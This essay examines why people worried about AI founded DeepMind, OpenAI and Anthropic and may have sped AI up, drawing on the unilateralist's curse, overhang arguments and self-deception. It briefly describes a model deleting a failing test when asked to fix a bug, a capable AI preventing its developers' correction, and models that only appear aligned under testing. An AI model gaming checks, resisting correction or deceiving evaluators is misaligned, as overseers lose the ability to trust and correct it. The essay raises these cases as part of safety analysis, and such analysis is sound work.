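# The politician's syllogism in AI development: why speeding AI up is easier than making it go well

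## The politician's syllogism and three AI companies founded out of worry about AI

The politician's syllogism is a fallacy with two premises and a conclusion: we must do something; this is something; therefore we must do this. The name comes from *Yes, Prime Minister*, a BBC television comedy about a British prime minister, Jim Hacker, and the civil servants who try to manage him. In the episode "Power to the People", broadcast on 7 January 1988, local councils keep obstructing Hacker's government, and he warms to a professor's plan for radical reform. According to British Comedy Guide's *TV schedule Thursday 7th January 1988* (1988), neither Sir Humphrey Appleby, the country's most senior civil servant, nor a militant council leader is keen on the plan. Sir Humphrey takes his worries to his predecessor, Sir Arnold Robinson, and they attribute Hacker's enthusiasm to politician's logic. Members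 of the House of Commons quoted the syllogism in debates in 2005 and 2013, and the economist Paul Krugman used it in an American debate about the Medicare eligibility age.

The two civil servants compare Hacker's reasoning to arguing that my dog must be a cat because all cats have four legs and so does my dog. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because many four-legged animals are not cats. Logicians call this mistake an undistributed middle. In the politician's version, the term the premises share is "something". The first premise is that we must do at least one thing from a long list. The second premise is that A is on the list. It doesn't follow that we must do A in particular. A doctor who finds a patient bleeding heavily must do something, and giving the patient aspirin is something, but aspirin makes it harder for blood to clot.

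The argument needs another premise, that the proposed action can be expected to turn out at least as well as every alternative, including doing nothing. "We must do something" means at most that some available action is better than doing nothing, and the proposed action may not be that one. Supporting the missing premise requires listing the alternatives and estimating what would happen under each, and a person who feels that time is short may do neither.

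A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Hacker's reform might have been excellent, and his reasoning gives no evidence either way. His critics, Sir Humphrey and Sir Arnold, were not neutral either. They thought doing anything was worse than doing nothing, because action tends to loosen the civil service's hold on power.

Some people who work on AI safety accuse their own colleagues of politician's logic. They argue that people who fear advanced AI feel they must do something about it, and that the most readily available option usually brings advanced AI closer. Their main examples are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the founders spoke about the dangers of AI when most of the industry did not, and the companies now build some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

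### What there was to worry about

The founders had in mind a kind of AI that did not yet exist, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which TIME describes as "an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do". The term is imprecise because a machine will probably be far better than people at some tasks while it is still worse at others. Superintelligence usually means a system well beyond human ability in all areas.

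Researchers distinguish an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. Finding the bug is a matter of capability, while choosing to fix it rather than quietly delete the test that exposed it is a matter of alignment. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier labs.

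Alignment is difficult partly because of how modern AI works. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described deep learning, the technique behind the then-recent progress, as a break with hand-coding a new algorithm for each problem. Engineers design a structure that can become many different algorithms, and the data they feed it determine which one. So nobody writes the finished system's behaviour line by line or can simply read its aims off the code.

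The case for expecting a catastrophe builds on this. Developers may train a system whose aims differ from the ones they meant to give it. While the system is weak, they can notice and correct the error. Once it can out-plan them, it may be able to prevent the correction, and its aims will then matter more than theirs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, says there are no examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Mallaby (2026) quotes the remark without objection in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answers that Hinton exaggerated, since the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* controls mice and cats train people to feed them. These exceptions show that Hinton's claim is too strong, but they offer little reassurance, because the parasite evolved its control over mice over a long time and nobody has had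 that long to learn to control AI.

Other fears apply even if AI does exactly what it is told. A government could use it to terrorise its people, and a company that got to AGI well before its rivals could end up with more power than anyone should have. The founders of the three companies did not all fear the same thing, and these differences affected what they chose to do.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Of the three, Legg's worry is the easiest to document. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit already concerned with the risks. As DeepMind's chief scientist, Legg often brought up how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how people would react. He told TIME that many found that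 sort of thing "completely bonkers".

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to lead to human extinction, he said much depended on definitions. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

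Two of his other answers bear on what DeepMind later did. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI, Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and any abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. His answer implies that researchers have to build AI, or at least learn a lot about building it, before they can make it safe. He also thought that awareness of the risk was too low, but he was uneasy about raising it. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might start to panic in secret, which could lead to an arms race.

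Hassabis had more mixed motives, and fear of AI doesn't fully explain why he founded DeepMind. The reviewer of Mallaby's book describes a man who sees himself as a pure scientist and hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein, and who also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy in a science fiction novel on whom humanity's fate depends. As Mallaby tells it, Hassabis shared the assumption that the best chance of safe AI lay in a "singleton", meaning one project with no rival close behind it. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to build a safe superintelligence, something like the Manhattan Project's wartime camp in New Mexico. The idea, which came up in conversation from time to time, required that nobody else start a second project.

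DeepMind's need for money led it in another direction. The investor Peter Thiel had backed the company in 2010, partly because so few others believed in it, but by late 2012 he would not invest more. Hassabis disliked raising funds. In 2014 he sold the company to Google, although Facebook offered more. After talking to Mark Zuckerberg, he had concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also turned down Elon Musk. According to the *Book review*, he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety.

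In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind, and Legg's title became chief AGI scientist. The combined lab develops the Gemini models, which Google uses to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI

The second company, OpenAI, was founded in response to the first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out in the later lawsuit between the two men and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A longer extract in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* includes Altman's proposal for a "Manhattan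 Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, while the staff would earn what they might at a start-up.

Altman's email is more than the bare syllogism, because it compares two worlds, one in which Google builds AGI first and one in which somebody else does. He preferred the second, and dismissed all other possibilities in a single sentence, the one with "almost definitely not" in it.

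Musk's fear was more personal. In one of the emails collected in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, recalled his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Musk feared the arrangement that Hassabis regarded as safe, a single project without competitors.

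The founders did think about safeguards. On 20 November 2015, Altman proposed a plan for the bylaws in an email that OpenAI has since published. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. Musk disliked the structure because he thought combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

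The public announcement, signed by Brockman and Sutskever, followed on 11 December 2015 and named Altman and Musk as co-chairs. It did not mention Google. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, but could also do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". Because nobody could predict when it would arrive, they thought the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and they intended OpenAI to become that institution. As a nonprofit, it would not need to make money. It would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, who included Thiel, Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion.

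OpenAI's founding announcement, as reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), said the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". Conn posted that text the same day on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In June 2026, the version on OpenAI's own website ended at "as possible", without the word "safely".

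In Mallaby's account, Hassabis felt double-crossed by OpenAI's founding, and people who believed in a single project saw it as "the Fall". Musk and Hoffman had recently sat in on a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, held at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and had listened to DeepMind's plans. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI.

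Eleven years later, OpenAI is one of the most valuable private companies in the world. In 2022 it released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous. It has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and expects to do so in 2027, according to a CNBC report carried in Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Its latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion, 1,250 times the sum its first backers pledged. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes that target as a reduced one.

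### Anthropic

In 2021, researchers who had left OpenAI founded the third company, Anthropic, in San Francisco, with Dario Amodei as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* also lists Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown as founders, and other accounts add Benjamin Mann. The group said they left because of differences over OpenAI's direction on AI safety.

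Several of them had worried about safety for years. Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped turn alignment into an experimental subject. He also led the work that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that ChatGPT descends from. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei accepted that larger models might worsen the dangers the company had warned about. He concluded that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible, then hold off releasing them and use its lead over less careful developers to make them safe.

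In 2021, Anthropic's founders proposed a company that would put safety first. Many people in the small community of AI safety researchers and donors welcomed it. Prominent figures advised engineers to apply for jobs there, and sympathetic billionaires invested. Anthropic first did research that it kept largely in house, and later turned to selling its Claude models, mostly to businesses.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It had also committed to spending nearly $900 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. In November it raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), ahead of the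 $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Further shares and a private placement brought the total to about $119.5 billion, at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion.

In a video for investors, Amodei said AI could bring "an age of miracles" if done right, but that Anthropic would have to address the risks very carefully "as we have a viable business at the same time". The full headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) calls that period "filled with contradictions".

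### The people who named the danger now lead the race

The three foundings look like a chain. At each step, people worried about who would build AGI, or how, responded by founding another company to build it. Hassabis wanted one careful project. Altman and Musk did not trust Google with it, so they started OpenAI. The Amodeis and their colleagues fell out with OpenAI over safety and started Anthropic.

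The companies also share backers. Thiel invested in both DeepMind and OpenAI. Musk invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it, co-chaired OpenAI, and later founded his own AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Google owns DeepMind and holds a large stake in Anthropic. When Anthropic went public, a group of technology companies including Google and Microsoft agreed to invest a further $26 billion in total, according to the Milwaukee Sun.

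None of this resembles the single secluded team. Five months after ChatGPT launched, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Twelve years earlier, Legg had mentioned the possibility of an arms race.

People can know that a technology is dangerous and work on it for unrelated reasons. Hinton once told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet." His answer is not an example of the politician's syllogism, because he did not give the danger as his reason for going ahead. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did give that reason, and DeepMind's founders did too, though less single-mindedly.

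Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that the three leading AGI companies pushed hard towards AGI "under the banner of safety". He is troubled that people who set out to make AI safe did so much to bring it sooner. However, he is not confident that speeding AI up has been bad for the world, and he does not accuse the people involved of caring less than others. He thinks alignment researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other community of their size.

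## The argument that speeding up is easier than steering

The simplest answer to what troubles Ngo is that speeding AI up was easier than making it safe. A reader proposed this as a baseline hypothesis in a comment on the first of his retrospective posts, writing that it was "much easier to advance capabilities than alignment", especially while AI systems were weak. If so, the reader added, it isn't clear that anybody made a mistake, because there may have been no practical way to get a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities.

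The hypothesis fits the politician's syllogism well. If "something" covers a long list of actions and one kind is much easier than the rest, people who choose without comparing them will mostly choose the easy kind. The full argument below is a reconstruction from Ngo's posts, the replies to them and older work on group decisions, and no single writer has made it in this form.

1. People who fear advanced AI want to do something about it soon.
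2. Of the things they could do, speeding AI up is usually easier than steering it or slowing it down.
3. People in a hurry tend to choose the easiest action that they can defend as a response to the danger, without comparing it carefully with the others.
4. So their efforts, taken together, mostly speed AI up.
5. Speeding AI up costs more safety than those efforts add.
6. So fear of AI tends to make AI more dangerous.

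Here, speeding AI up means doing anything that brings more capable AI sooner, whatever the motive. Steering means changing what kind of AI people build, who builds it and with what safeguards.

The argument is about many people's combined efforts, so one founder who compared the options carefully does not refute it. Speeding up could be easier than steering even if everyone involved were sincere and nobody were greedy, though some critics think the people involved deceive themselves about their motives.

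The relative ease of speeding AI up explains, at most, why people worried about AI do it. It cannot show that they are doing harm, since the easiest action is sometimes also the best one.

### One lab can speed AI up, but a halt needs nearly all of them

A lab can speed AI up without anybody's agreement. When it trains a better model, its competitors see what is possible and try to match it. But if it stops its own work to slow AI down, the others will carry on, so a halt works only if nearly every capable lab joins.

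The list of capable labs can grow quickly. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, a reply to Ngo, considers a pledge by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic not to race. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, scored one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. A year later Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. From then on, a pledge would have had to include Meta and xAI. The three companies could instead have promised to stay within a fixed distance of the best outside model, but then the outside labs would have determined how fast they moved.

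Selfishness makes agreement harder, but the problem would exist without it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all care only about the common good. Each of them can take a step that affects everybody, and decides by their own estimate of whether the step is good. A harmful step will be taken if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it good, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

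If each of *N* labs has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and the labs judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 20 labs and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a model in which each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the step is mildly harmful, with a true value that is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. A single actor then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time, and the probability that at least one of four actors does is about 50%. The estimates are unbiased on average, but somebody takes the step whenever the highest one is above zero. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates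 an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example that is close to the case of AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

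The same arithmetic applies to a halt that any lab can spoil. If each of 20 labs has a 90% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all of them do is only 12%. Even if each lab is 99% reliable, the halt fails almost one time in five. If the law instead gave each of many parties a veto over new AI systems, the opposite error could occur, because one overly pessimistic party could deprive everyone of a good system.

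So we can't use the unilateralist's curse to determine whether speeding AI up is harmful. Somebody will probably do it even if it is harmful, but if it is good, nothing has gone wrong when the most optimistic lab goes ahead.

#### When the labs think alike

The 88% figure assumes that the labs judge independently, but AI labs do not. They hire one another's staff, read the same papers and watch the same test scores. If all 20 shared one opinion, the probability of a wrong decision to go ahead would be 10%, as if there were only one lab. If they fell into four camps, each with a single shared opinion, it would be 34%.

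However, if 20 labs share an opinion and it is wrong, all 20 go ahead together, which practically never happens when they judge independently. That may be worse if the danger grows with the number of competitors. Shared pressure, for example from investors, can also make every lab more likely to err. If the labs split into four camps that err independently, each with a 25% chance of error, the probability that at least one camp wrongly goes ahead is back up to 68%.

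Labs also decide more than once. A single lab that faces 20 decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of error, has the same 88% chance of going wrong at least once.

#### Whether thoughtful labs can escape the curse

A lab that knows about the curse can correct for it by reasoning that its decision matters only if no other lab goes ahead. In that case, the other labs, which know as much as it does, have probably all judged the step harmful, so its own favourable judgement is probably mistaken.

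*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through this reasoning for scientists who must decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. Suppose there are 15 scientists, each of whom judges the paper correctly 75% of the time, and that publishing a bad paper is as bad as suppressing a good one. If they all follow their own judgement, a bad paper is published about 99% of the time. They can't all stay silent, because then each scientist would learn nothing from the others' silence and would have a reason to publish after all. The solution is for each scientist who likes the paper to publish it with a probability of about 15%. On the post's formulas, a bad paper is then published about 43% of the time. A majority vote among the scientists would reduce this to about 2%. A commenter on the post points out that the analysis doesn't hold if the scientists' errors are not independent.

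Another reason AI labs would struggle to use this correction is that it requires them to imagine that nobody else is going ahead, while the founders of OpenAI assumed that somebody else would. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but Altman thought it mattered a great deal whether Google or somebody else built AGI first. The curse is therefore a better model of starting a race, or of being the first to release some new kind of system, than of joining a race already under way.

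The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects by listing people who did good by acting alone, among them Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves to escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to make doctors wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues admit that more deference to the group might not have improved the past. They suggest that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that people in earlier centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that a push towards acting alone did some good. The post makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, and says that people who want others to hold back should argue from specific harms. For AI, this means that someone who cites the curse still has to show why a particular step is dangerous.

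### Money, talent and computing power help almost every plan

Suppose one person wants to build a safe AGI before anyone else, another wants to examine powerful models for flaws, a third wants a say in how governments regulate AI, and a fourth wants to get rich and fund research. Each plan will go better with more money, talented staff and computing power, so people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree to acquire these first.

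AI safety researchers know this pattern from their own theory. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, because resources are useful for almost any goal. By the same reasoning, people who want to save the world from such systems would also tend to acquire resources.

Efforts at steering don't add up in the same way, because people who agree that AI needs steering disagree about the direction. Hassabis imagined one secluded project, while OpenAI's founders promised to publish their work. As a rough illustration, suppose ten groups each put one unit of effort into acquiring resources and one into a disputed question, such as whether labs should publish their models. The efforts to acquire resources sum to 10. If each group is equally likely to push for or against publication, most of those efforts cancel,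 typically leaving a net effort of about √10, or 3.2. With 100 groups, the totals are 100 and about 10. This exaggerates the disagreement, since safety researchers do agree on some things, such as testing a model before releasing it. But on questions where they disagree, adding groups increases a movement's resources much faster than its net effort in either direction.

Acquiring resources doesn't have to speed up AI. A donor can raise money and spend it on mathematicians who never train a model. A frontier lab has less choice, because it spends most of the money it raises on computing power and staff to build better models, which attract the next investors. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo also mentions that Situational Awareness, a fund whose founder used to work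 on safety at OpenAI, invested $400 million to break a bottleneck in chip production.

Ngo finds that people worried about AI have given reasons to speed up most of the things AI progress depends on, including algorithms, investment and public understanding of what AI can do. Safety advocates in Washington have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. Several people who work on AI governance told Ngo they were considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. Each of these proposals might be sensible on its own. A European project could steer AI towards European values, but it would certainly have to hire researchers and buy chips first.

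### Nobody gets credit for holding back

A team that makes a model better at programming can point to a higher test score, and customers will pay for the improvement, but a team that prevents an accident has no visible result to show. Progress in alignment is also hard to measure, because a model that behaves well in a test may share its developers' aims or may only have learned what the testers want to see.

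The rewards for speed are very large. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* notes that the leading companies see trillions of dollars in potential value, so a pause for alignment research looks to them like "economic suicide". Governments have a similar incentive because they fear a rival will get the military benefits first.

Safety was a small part of AI research well before the present boom. Hobbhahn and Räuker, two writers on AI safety, searched for papers from 2021 and found 533 that matched a set of safety keywords, compared with 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning in general, a little over 1 in 100. They call the method crude, and the small share does not by itself show that poor rewards kept people away. But a researcher who followed the crowd in 2021 almost certainly worked on something other than safety.

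The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague shows what researchers can give up by holding back. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed why language models were bad at long tasks. The models had no equivalent of pen and paper for writing down intermediate steps. They also needed a harness, which is software around a model that lets it use tools and keep track of its work. The members thought that adding these would be an easy way to make models more capable. They published nothing about them and went back to the theory of agents made up of other agents.

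Jan Kulveit, who leads the group, told the story in a comment on *What just happened?*. He thinks ACS might have grown and made its members richer and more famous if it had pursued the ideas. Instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money, because "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". Funding has improved since 2026. Kulveit has an interest in this account, and funders may have had other reasons for their caution. Other people were also working on both ideas by early 2023, so the group's silence may have delayed AI very little. But even if the delay had been large, outsiders could not have known its size and would have had trouble rewarding the group for it.

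Kulveit's second example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and warned the public. Many people in the field now admire his integrity. Kulveit suggests that with even more foresight, Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him.

Anybody can claim to have kept a dangerous idea secret, so a community that rewarded such claims would soon hear a lot of them. One reader of Ngo's posts suggested publishing a hash of the idea, a short string of characters computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but the writer can later release the text and prove that it existed when the hash was published. Another reader had considered doing this but gave up, because showing that an idea was any good would require writing it out in detail and perhaps running experiments, which is a lot of work for something one intends never to use.

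Some people hold back anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the institute that gave Legg his prize, made its research secret by default. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common, and did not spread the word. Ngo observes that the people who make these sacrifices tend to be outsiders with few resources, which may be partly because making them keeps people outsiders. A lab can use a striking result to hire more researchers only if it publishes the result, so over the years the field would fill with people who speed AI up even if nobody's character changed.

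### The preference for acting and adding

Psychologists have found that people sometimes act when they would do better to keep still. The best-known evidence is *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar, Ritov and colleagues, 2007), which analysed 286 penalty kicks from top football leagues and championships. Goalkeepers dived 94% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went to the middle of the goal. They saved about 13% of kicks when they dived and 33% when they stayed in the centre. The researchers' explanation is that diving is the norm, so a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving the wrong way.

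The football evidence is limited. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for only 18 of the kicks and saved 6, which is a small sample for estimating a save rate. If they stayed more often, kickers would notice and aim for the corners. A goalkeeper also has less than a second to move, whereas Altman and Musk exchanged emails for months.

People don't always prefer to act, either. In 1990, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov, who later co-wrote the goalkeeper study, found that many people were reluctant to vaccinate a child if the vaccine might kill, even when it would save more children than it killed. People's preference seems to depend on which choice counts as normal. In Silicon Valley, starting a company is a normal response to a problem, so it may have felt like the safe choice there. But the goalkeeper study cannot explain why worried people would speed AI up rather than campaign for a ban, which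 is also an action.

*People Systematically Overlook Subtractive Changes* (Adams, Converse, Hales and Klotz, 2021) describes an experiment in which 197 people were given a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. They had to make the roof strong enough to hold a brick above a toy figure. They earned a dollar if they succeeded and paid ten cents for every piece they added. The cheapest solution was to remove the corner block so that the roof could rest on the solid part below. Only 41% did this, but 61% did when the instructions mentioned that removing pieces was free. In other experiments, people had to make patterns on a screen symmetrical, and they missed the subtractive solution more often when they had to do something else at the same time.

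This is closer to the politician's syllogism, in which people who feel rushed overlook some options. A person who worries about reckless AI labs may think of founding a careful lab before they think of having fewer labs. But participants in the experiment could remove the block, whereas Altman couldn't remove Google's AI programme. He had also considered stopping AI, since his email to Musk began with that possibility. Subtraction neglect may explain why he gave up on stopping so quickly, but the simpler explanation is that he could start a new project. The psychological reasons for thinking that speeding up is easier are the ones least connected to AI.

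### When added safety makes up for lost time

Even if worried people mostly speed AI up, they may add enough safety to compensate. Hobbhahn and Räuker describe several views on this. Some people think anything that brings AGI sooner is bad. Others accept some acceleration as a side effect of useful safety work. Still others think careful labs must be ahead to control who gets access to the technology. Hardly anybody in the field wants to accelerate outright, since that would make sense only if alignment were solved or sure to be solved in time. Hobbhahn and Räuker do not think any of the three more common views is clearly best. They think avoiding acceleration would be the default if everyone in AI worked on alignment, and that the case for anything else comes from having to deal with people who don't.

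Suppose the field of AI safety makes 10 units of progress a month, and a new project would add 15 units but bring AGI two months nearer. The field would lose two months of work, or 20 units, for a net loss of 5. The project would look productive, and everything its staff published might be useful, but the field would know less when AGI arrived than it would have without the project.

In general, the net effect is *b* − *vt*, where *b* is the safety progress the project adds, *v* is the value of a month and *t* is the number of months lost. With these numbers, the net effect is zero if the project loses a month and a half, or if a month is worth 7.5 units. The calculation counts only safety progress, so it leaves out any good AGI might do by arriving earlier.

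It also treats all months as equal. Suppose researchers learn more once they can study systems close to AGI, so that an early month is worth 5 units and a late month is worth 20. The result then depends on which months the field loses. A project that improves today's models shortens the present stage of development. The final stage starts sooner but may last as long as before, in which case the field loses only early months.

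| What happens to the field's time | Units lost | Units added by the project | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses two average months, worth 10 each | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Loses two early months, worth 5 each | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Loses two late months, worth 20 each | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Loses one early and one late month | 25 | 15 | −10 |
| Loses three early months, gains one late month | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 | +20 |

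If early months were more valuable than late ones, perhaps because later work depends on ideas that take a long time to develop, the signs would flip. The net effect would be −25 for a project that took away two early months and +5 for one that took away two late months.

The last row of the table is the argument from overhang. An overhang is unused room for fast progress, such as a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly exploit with a better method. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, has argued that if developers avoid easy improvements now, others will make them all at once later, when more money is available and the systems are more dangerous. On this view, speeding up now makes progress slower at the end. Christiano would rather training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because spending that starts low can jump.

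*What just happened?* is sceptical of the overhang argument. Ngo starts from the ordinary assumption that progress compounds because earlier work lets people do more later. A project that speeds up the early stage would then shorten the late stage too, as in the fourth row. The overhang argument works only if something holds AI back later on. Ngo complains of a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the supposed limit is always whichever input safety researchers have not yet found a reason to speed up. The strongest candidate for a bottleneck was computing hardware, which takes years to build. But some of the same researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself very quickly through better software alone, in which case a shortage of hardware would not slow the final stage.

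The value of a month also depends on what people outside the labs do with it. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the worst news is that society is not getting ready for AI, which is perhaps the best argument for a pause. But the post also expresses doubt that governments would use the extra time wisely. If 3 of the 10 monthly units depend on governments and they do nothing, a month is worth only 7 units, and the project has a net gain of 1 unit.

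Some work does not go faster when more people join it. If a theory needs ten years of thought, with each step building on the last, and AGI is eleven years away, then losing two years means nobody will finish the theory in time, and no amount of work on other projects can make up for that.

The field may also have to reach a threshold, say 1,000 units, before AGI arrives. If AGI is 100 months away, the field will just get there without the project but fall 5 units short with it. If AGI is 200 months away, the field will finish with or without the project, and if it is 50 months away, the field will get about halfway in either case. *How hard a problem is alignment?* asks whether the work will be done in time and answers "Very likely not". If the shortfall is large, a project of this size makes little difference, and only much more research or much more time would help.

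This assumes that people know the numbers, but they know some much better than others. Researchers publish the 15 units under their own names, but nobody records the two months, which the whole field loses. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work in the labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the benefits were larger in many cases, but felt uneasy living with the arguments day to day. If a team estimates that its project will lose one month instead of two, the net effect appears to be +5, and the team will go ahead in good faith.

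The unilateralist's curse applies to these estimates as well. Suppose that 20 teams each consider a project whose true net effect is −5, and that their independent estimates have a standard deviation of 5. Each team has a 16% chance of concluding that its project would help, but the chance that at least one team goes ahead is about 97%.

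## The explanation from self-deception, and its critics

The 20 teams in that calculation made honest mistakes, since each was as likely to underrate its project as to overrate it. Some critics of the AI companies think the real mistakes were less innocent, because people who feared AI drifted towards conclusions that suited them and their colleagues were too polite or too frightened to say so.

Richard Ngo makes this case at greatest length in *What just happened?*. He joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he counts himself among the people he criticises. Other critics don't allege self-deception. Nielsen (2025) called much alignment work "well-intentioned" in *ASI existential risk*, but still thought it sped up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Showing that worried people sped AI up therefore isn't enough to establish that they deceived themselves.

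### Room to choose a convenient story

People in AI safety often justify a project by its effect on the margin, meaning the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. But nobody can observe the world without it. Suppose a lab offers a worried researcher a job improving its language models. If the researcher declines, the lab may progress more slowly, it may hire somebody equally good who cares less about safety, or a more reckless rival may overtake it. None of these outcomes is absurd, and the researcher can't run an experiment to find out which would happen. Someone who wants the job may find the last two a little more convincing than the evidence justifies.

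Ngo thinks people in the field did this repeatedly. Their stated aim, to advance alignment more than capabilities, overlaps with other aims, so if one justification for a project fails, another is usually available. A project that does little for alignment today might still allow more time for alignment work later, or use up easy improvements in capabilities so that later progress is slower.

One reader of Ngo's post called a common form of this reasoning "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good they do but assume that the harm would have happened anyway. A researcher who helps release a better chatbot might say that a rival would have released one within six months. That may be true, but if the rival would also have copied the chatbot's safety features in that time, the researcher has brought both the harm and the benefit forward by the same amount. Another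 reader found the accusation ungenerous, arguing that a lab has to keep up with the frontier if it wants to influence safety there.

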